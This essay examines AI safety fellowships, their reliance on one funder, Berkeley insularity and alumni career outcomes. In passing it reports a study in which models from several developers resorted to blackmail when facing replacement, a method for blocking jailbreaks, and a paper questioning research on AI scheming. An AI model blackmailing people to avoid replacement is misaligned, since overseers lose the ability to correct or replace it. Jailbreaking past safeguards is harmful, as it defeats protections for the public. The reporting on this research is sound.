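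The drawback is a narrower network. A CLR fellow who decides after six weeks that s-risk research isn't for them may have met few people who work on anything else. This matters less for fellows who run experiments on language models, because that skill is useful elsewhere, and Tan's project led to a long-term collaboration with the UK AISI. It matters even less at GovAI, whose alumni work in governments, think tanks and AI companies. An eight-week fellowship is also a fairly quick way to find out that a subject is the wrong one. For people undecided between technical work and policy, though, ERA or a larger general program is a safer choice.

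Company programs have a different advantage, which is that the mentor's employer can use the results. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Given only a few examples of an attack, the method could block the whole class. It became a key part of the protections Anthropic applies to models that might help someone build dangerous weapons. An outside researcher with the same idea would have had to persuade the company to adopt it.

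In return, fellows depend on an employer's agenda, which limits the questions they study more than it keeps embarrassing results from being published. A fellow who hopes for a job has little reason to study whether the company should slow down, and the mentors are unlikely to propose that project. But Anthropic did publish a study in which its fellows helped test 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own, in simulated companies and found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail when facing replacement. Anthropic now uses this study to advertise the program.

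A fellowship's agenda can also move away from safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks for the January 2027 cohort in safety, security, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance. Judging by their names, the last two tracks could make models more capable as easily as safer.

The concern with OpenAI's fellowship is that the company may lose interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that the company announced it hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams working on the risks of very advanced AI. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article, since a program with an outside partner and a full timetable must have taken more than a few hours to plan. The closures matter more, because OpenAI had promised one of those teams, superalignment, 20%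 of its computing power over four years. If the company can drop that commitment, a five-month pilot may not lead to a lasting place for fellows in its safety research.

| Program | Seniority | Supervision | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | Early-career to established professionals | Mentor and research managers | London | AI governance; research or applied work |
| GovAI, Washington | Promising undergraduates to established professionals | Mentor and fellowship manager | Washington | US AI policy |
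| CLR | Students to experienced researchers | Mentor within CLR's team | London preferred | S-risks, mostly through empirical research |
| ERA | Undergraduates to senior professionals | Mentor and research support | Cambridge, England | Technical safety, technical governance, governance |
| Anthropic | Strong technical skills; no PhD needed | Anthropic researchers | Berkeley, London or remote | Empirical research on Anthropic's priorities |
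| OpenAI | Research ability over credentials | OpenAI mentors | Constellation in Berkeley, or remote | Safety and alignment, in OpenAI's priority areas |

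## Does the field depend too much on Berkeley and one funder?

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, helped fund Constellation's Berkeley office and mentioned that some of its own staff worked there. Fellows from Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs now work there too. Some critics think that people who share offices and a funder end up sharing opinions. Others object to charities training staff for rich AI companies. Still others point out that people who live elsewhere, or who don't do research, have few ways into the field. A second big funder in Berkeley might widen the range of ideas, but it would do little for those people.

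### How much money comes from Coefficient Giving

The funder's records show $22.95 million in grants to Constellation, most of it from two grants in June 2024. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists their purpose as research, workshops and field-building, including fellowships. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. The records don't show how much of the $22.95 million went to Astra or what share of Constellation's income it makes up.

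MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave $20.0 million of that, or 96%. The next largest donor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), gave $450,000.

Coefficient Giving's direct share was lower in 2024, at 65% of $6.2 million. Its total share was 89% if the $1.5 million that BERI gave that year also came from Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* records $2.64 million that BERI had received for MATS a few months earlier.

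MATS depends on one funder more heavily than the field as a whole does. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs, former Astra fellow Zurek guesses that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money. Zurek also notes that the funder avoids whole categories of projects.

One such category came up in an online discussion around the end of 2024. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff confirmed that Good Ventures didn't see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center policy advocacy. The staff member said other donors would fund this work and that good projects were scarcer than money. A critic answered that the funder's choices had kept it from meeting people who could run such projects. It's hard to tell who was right, because there is no record of projects that nobody proposed.

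### Do shared offices narrow the range of ideas?

When Constellation announced the first Astra round in 2023, a reader objected that most mentors worked on interpretability, worked on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior, or thought about alignment much as Paul Christiano does. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is known for trying to align systems built with current machine learning methods. Another reader named researchers with different approaches who weren't mentors, such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who work on the mathematical theory of agents. This reader only partly agreed with the complaint, because some Astra mentors were interested in s-risks and few researchers take those other approaches. Constellation said it might add mentors and asked which subjects people wanted.

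Astra still has no theory stream. MATS has one, so people interested in theory can apply there, though MATS has the same main funder as Astra.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more broadly that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can take over the field's priorities. Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Some academics who study language processing complain that the newcomers reinvent existing methods.

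The article also cites a paper about research on AI "scheming", which is when a system secretly works against its developers. According to the paper, this research could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and saw what they hoped to see. Most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

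The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. This evidently didn't stop Transformer from publishing the criticism, though the article criticizes the community more harshly than the funder's decisions.

These examples show that AI safety has fashions, but so do universities. Some academics also took up mechanistic interpretability, partly because students wanted advisors and there was money for it. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area, so the fashion wasn't permanent. Showing that Berkeley makes the problem worse would require comparing AI safety with a field whose researchers are more spread out, which Transformer doesn't do.

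Astra's list of mentors is a more direct measure of concentration. This is how the 45 people on Constellation's Astra page in November 2026 divide by employer:

| Employer | Strategy and governance | Empirical research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 13 | 0 |
| Safe AI Forum | 5 | 0 |
| Redwood Research | 0 | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | 4 | 0 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 3 | 0 |
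| RAND | 2 | 0 |
| acorn | 2 | 0 |
| Truthful AI | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 |
| Others, with one each | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **34** | **11** |

Coefficient Giving supplies 38% of the strategy mentors. One of the others, Julian Hazell, is a former Coefficient grantmaker who now works for another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Redwood, where Constellation began, supplies nearly half of the empirical mentors. The page mixes material from two rounds and doesn't list how many fellows each mentor takes, so these percentages may not match the share of fellows each organization mentors.

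The count does show that Astra gives people unusual access to funders. A fellow who wants to start an organization can learn how grantmakers think, and perhaps get to know the person who will assess the application. Someone in another city with an equally good idea has to apply without that contact. But grantmakers also have a good reason to mentor, because the field needs more of them and people probably learn the job best from those who do it. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, so if all 13 mentors are grantmakers, Astra's list includes between a fifth and two-fifths of them.

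We can't tell from the count whether the mentors are biased. The Open Philanthropy staff member said that colleagues often disagreed about which grants to recommend, and mentors may welcome criticism of their employer. Still, a fellow who thinks Coefficient Giving's strategy is mistaken might have to say so to a mentor who works there, and then ask the same organization for money. Some fellows will choose a safer topic to avoid this, even if no one tells them to.

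### Are charities training staff for AI companies?

A commenter on Kidd's November 2025 essay about founders argued that AI safety nonprofits lack the feedback that customers give a business. Their feedback comes instead from funders, AI companies and the Bay Area's sense of who is important, which all push in a similar direction. Much of the field's talent already works at AI companies, which gives those jobs prestige. Anyone who wants to grow quickly needs money from Open Philanthropy, whose dominant worldview the commenter thought was close to Anthropic's. From this perspective, MATS mostly recruits and trains machine learning talent for companies that could easily pay to do this themselves.

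Kidd agreed that people can focus too much on the best-known research agendas, especially when funders and highly paid company staff are close. Kidd said MATS counters this by choosing some mentors for their unusual views and appointing people who disagree with each other to the committee that selects mentors. MATS also requires committee members to declare and manage conflicts of interest involving employers, partners and frequent collaborators.

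These rules can stop someone from favoring a friend, but they do much less to counter an opinion that nearly everyone on a committee shares. Choosing unusual mentors counters it better, provided their fellows can find jobs afterwards.

The complaint about who pays is partly right. MATS lists no cash from AI companies since 2024. It lists computing credits and software access from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which it values at $255,000 in total, and research credits of unstated value from Thinking Machines. The companies' staff also serve as mentors. Their time is worth far more than the credits, but mentoring helps the companies recruit. Anthropic and OpenAI now fund their own fellowships, so charities no longer bear the whole cost.

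How serious this is depends on where fellows end up. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort are working in AI safety. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a call for applicants, gives a similar figure of 80% for people who finished MATS before 2025. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also reports about 80%, based on profiles from nine programs that don't include Astra.

| Figure | People covered | What counts | Likely bias |
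|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: over 80% | First cohort, planned for around 20 people | Full-time safety roles, including at AI companies | Constellation's own figure, with no date or method |
| MATS: 80% | Alumni from before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security, with AI companies among the employers | Comes from recruitment material, with no method |
| Clay: about 80% | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Clay's judgment, with no formal definition | Includes current fellows and misses people who don't list their fellowship |

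The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. MATS accounts for 218 of Clay's 647 profiles, so the two overlap heavily. Astra's first cohort had only about 20 people, so each person changes the rate by about five percentage points, and some of them, such as Lifland, were already well known in the field. Clay also found that 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship, and it isn't clear how many of them were counted as working in AI safety before they had a permanent job. Clay calls the 80% figure directional, and Zurek is also cautious about it.

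An older MATS survey shows how much the definition matters. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programs answered, and 78% said they worked on alignment or control. But only 49% had a job or internship in these areas, while the other 29% were doing independent research. Only 46% of those alumni responded to the survey. If all the rest had left the field, the true rate would have been 36%. That's very unlikely, but people who left probably had less reason to reply.

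None of the three 80% figures separates safety teams at AI companies from other employers. MATS counts more than 200 alumni at a group of organizations that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AISI, RAND and several nonprofits. Clay found that most alumni who stayed in the field worked for nonprofits. About 4.5% of all alumni, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Several of the nine programs focus on policy, and one trains journalists, so this share could easily be higher among technical researchers.

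Someone speaking for MATS said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. If 80% work in safety, about 10% would be in capabilities. The same person thought one new safety researcher could offset 10 or even 100 new capabilities researchers, because so few people work on safety. On that view, MATS would be worthwhile even if its record were much worse, but the offset estimate is a guess. Another commenter worried that some alignment research mainly solves the problems of current systems and so helps companies build stronger ones faster.

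A job on a company's safety team should count as safety work. The people there can test a model before release and change how the company trains it, which outsiders can rarely do. But programs should report these jobs separately, because the employer also benefits commercially and could have paid for the participants' training.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most fellows in that extension hoped to join one of these companies, but by December 2024 MATS had found no clear case of anyone succeeding. Of the group, 22% were doing PhDs and 17% hadn't found work. The companies' prestige therefore shaped fellows' plans well before many of them got jobs there. Anthropic has since hired over a third of the fellows from past cohorts of its own program, so the result might be different now.

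Charitable funding for training is easiest to justify when the training brings in people who would otherwise have done something else. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. This suggests the programs change careers. But the survey leaves out everyone who took part in a program and then left the field, and some of the 60% might have entered the field anyway.

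### Who can't get in?

In 2025 Clay argued that the programs' focus on research keeps useful people out. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Someone slightly too weak at research for a fellowship might be outstanding at advocacy or government work, but would never get the chance to show it. Employers then fill management and policy jobs with former researchers, because a research fellowship is the usual way to prove commitment.

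Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management job, a researcher who had done MATS and an experienced manager with an MBA, and thought many employers would wrongly see the researcher as more committed. A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would also choose the researcher, arguing that a researcher can be trained to manage people but an MBA graduate can't be taught enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having tried to teach mathematics to non-technical staff who all dropped out. These are good reasons to hire researchers to run research teams, but they don't explain why someone who organizes events or lobbies politicians should first have to complete a research fellowship.

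Zurek found in 2026 that many generalist jobs, such as those in operations or field-building, attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody suitable. Since generalists rarely get into fellowships, Zurek thinks personal connections are their most promising route to a job. That favors people who already live near the employers. Zurek got into field-building through an Astra track for it, spending six months in the Bay Area, and can't imagine an outsider making the switch without something similar.

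Zurek also wrote that outside AI safety there are almost no groups of experienced field-builders to recruit from. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find. Another reader found the claim astounding and pointed to environmental, labor and religious movements, which have organized people for decades. This objection is convincing, since an environmental group's organizers aren't hard to contact. They would still need to learn a lot about AI safety, but a fellowship could teach them.

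Programs have started to respond, for example with MATS's field-building track and the Generator Residency, but the field still trains far more researchers than generalists.

Another reader of Zurek's review wrote that people who talk about "talent" usually mean talent in the US and Europe, particularly the UK, and that the few openings for everyone else are mostly technical. Constellation helps Astra fellows with visas, but those from other continents still have to move for five months.

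Learning the same skills at home may not be enough. In 2025, MATS asked alumni what the program had done for them. Of the 123 who answered, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, so it probably overrepresents people for whom MATS went well. Even so, a good online course could provide only the first of these benefits.

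Defenders of concentration argue that it saves time, and many people in the field think little time is left. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar is "just so much easier" than checking a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is far too slow at the frontier of AI.

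Close contact probably helps fellows too. In MATS's 2024 survey, 82% of alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. This supports Constellation's argument for bringing fellows together, but a group in London or Cambridge could offer much of the same benefit as one in Berkeley. Altair's remark also shows a drawback of close contact, because when an employer saves time by turning to a familiar applicant, a stranger loses a chance at the job.

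Some of this would be easy to fix. Zurek suggests that programs tell rejected applicants when they came close, and invite them straight to a later stage of another program's selection. Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so they could fill some of the empty places from a shared list of near misses.

### Would money from Anthropic's staff help?

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees own shares. The company went public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. If even a small part of that money goes to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding could fall quickly.

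MATS's accounts show little sign of this so far. Its 2026 list has no cash donations, possibly because it is out of date. None of the 2025 donors is identified as an Anthropic employee, but some gifts came through funds such as Schwab Charitable, which can hide the original donor.

New donors also need advice on what to fund. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that most of the available capital has to pass through a tiny number of advisors. They expect a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. A recruitment post has reason to make the work sound important, but Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers also suggests that few people do it. If Anthropic's staff rely on these advisors, programs will have more donors, but the same few people will still decide who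 gets the money.

Donors who decide for themselves would weaken that bottleneck but could create a different conflict of interest. In 2026 one critic warned that organizations meant to hold Anthropic to account could come to depend on people whose wealth rises with its share price. Even without being told to, these donors would give more to groups whose work is compatible with the company's plans than to groups that want it to stop building more powerful models. The critic predicted that, if the concern was justified, Anthropic wealth would supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years.

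The critic also gave reasons why this might not happen. Anthropic's staff disagree with each other, and some may fund the company's opponents. Governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have also begun to pay for AI safety and governance work. Their money would do more to reduce the field's dependence on one funder, because it doesn't come from an AI company and they don't need Coefficient Giving's advisors to spend it. Money from Anthropic's staff would create an especially direct conflict of interest for fellowships, since a fellow could train at MATS, take a job at Anthropic, and later help pay for the next cohort.
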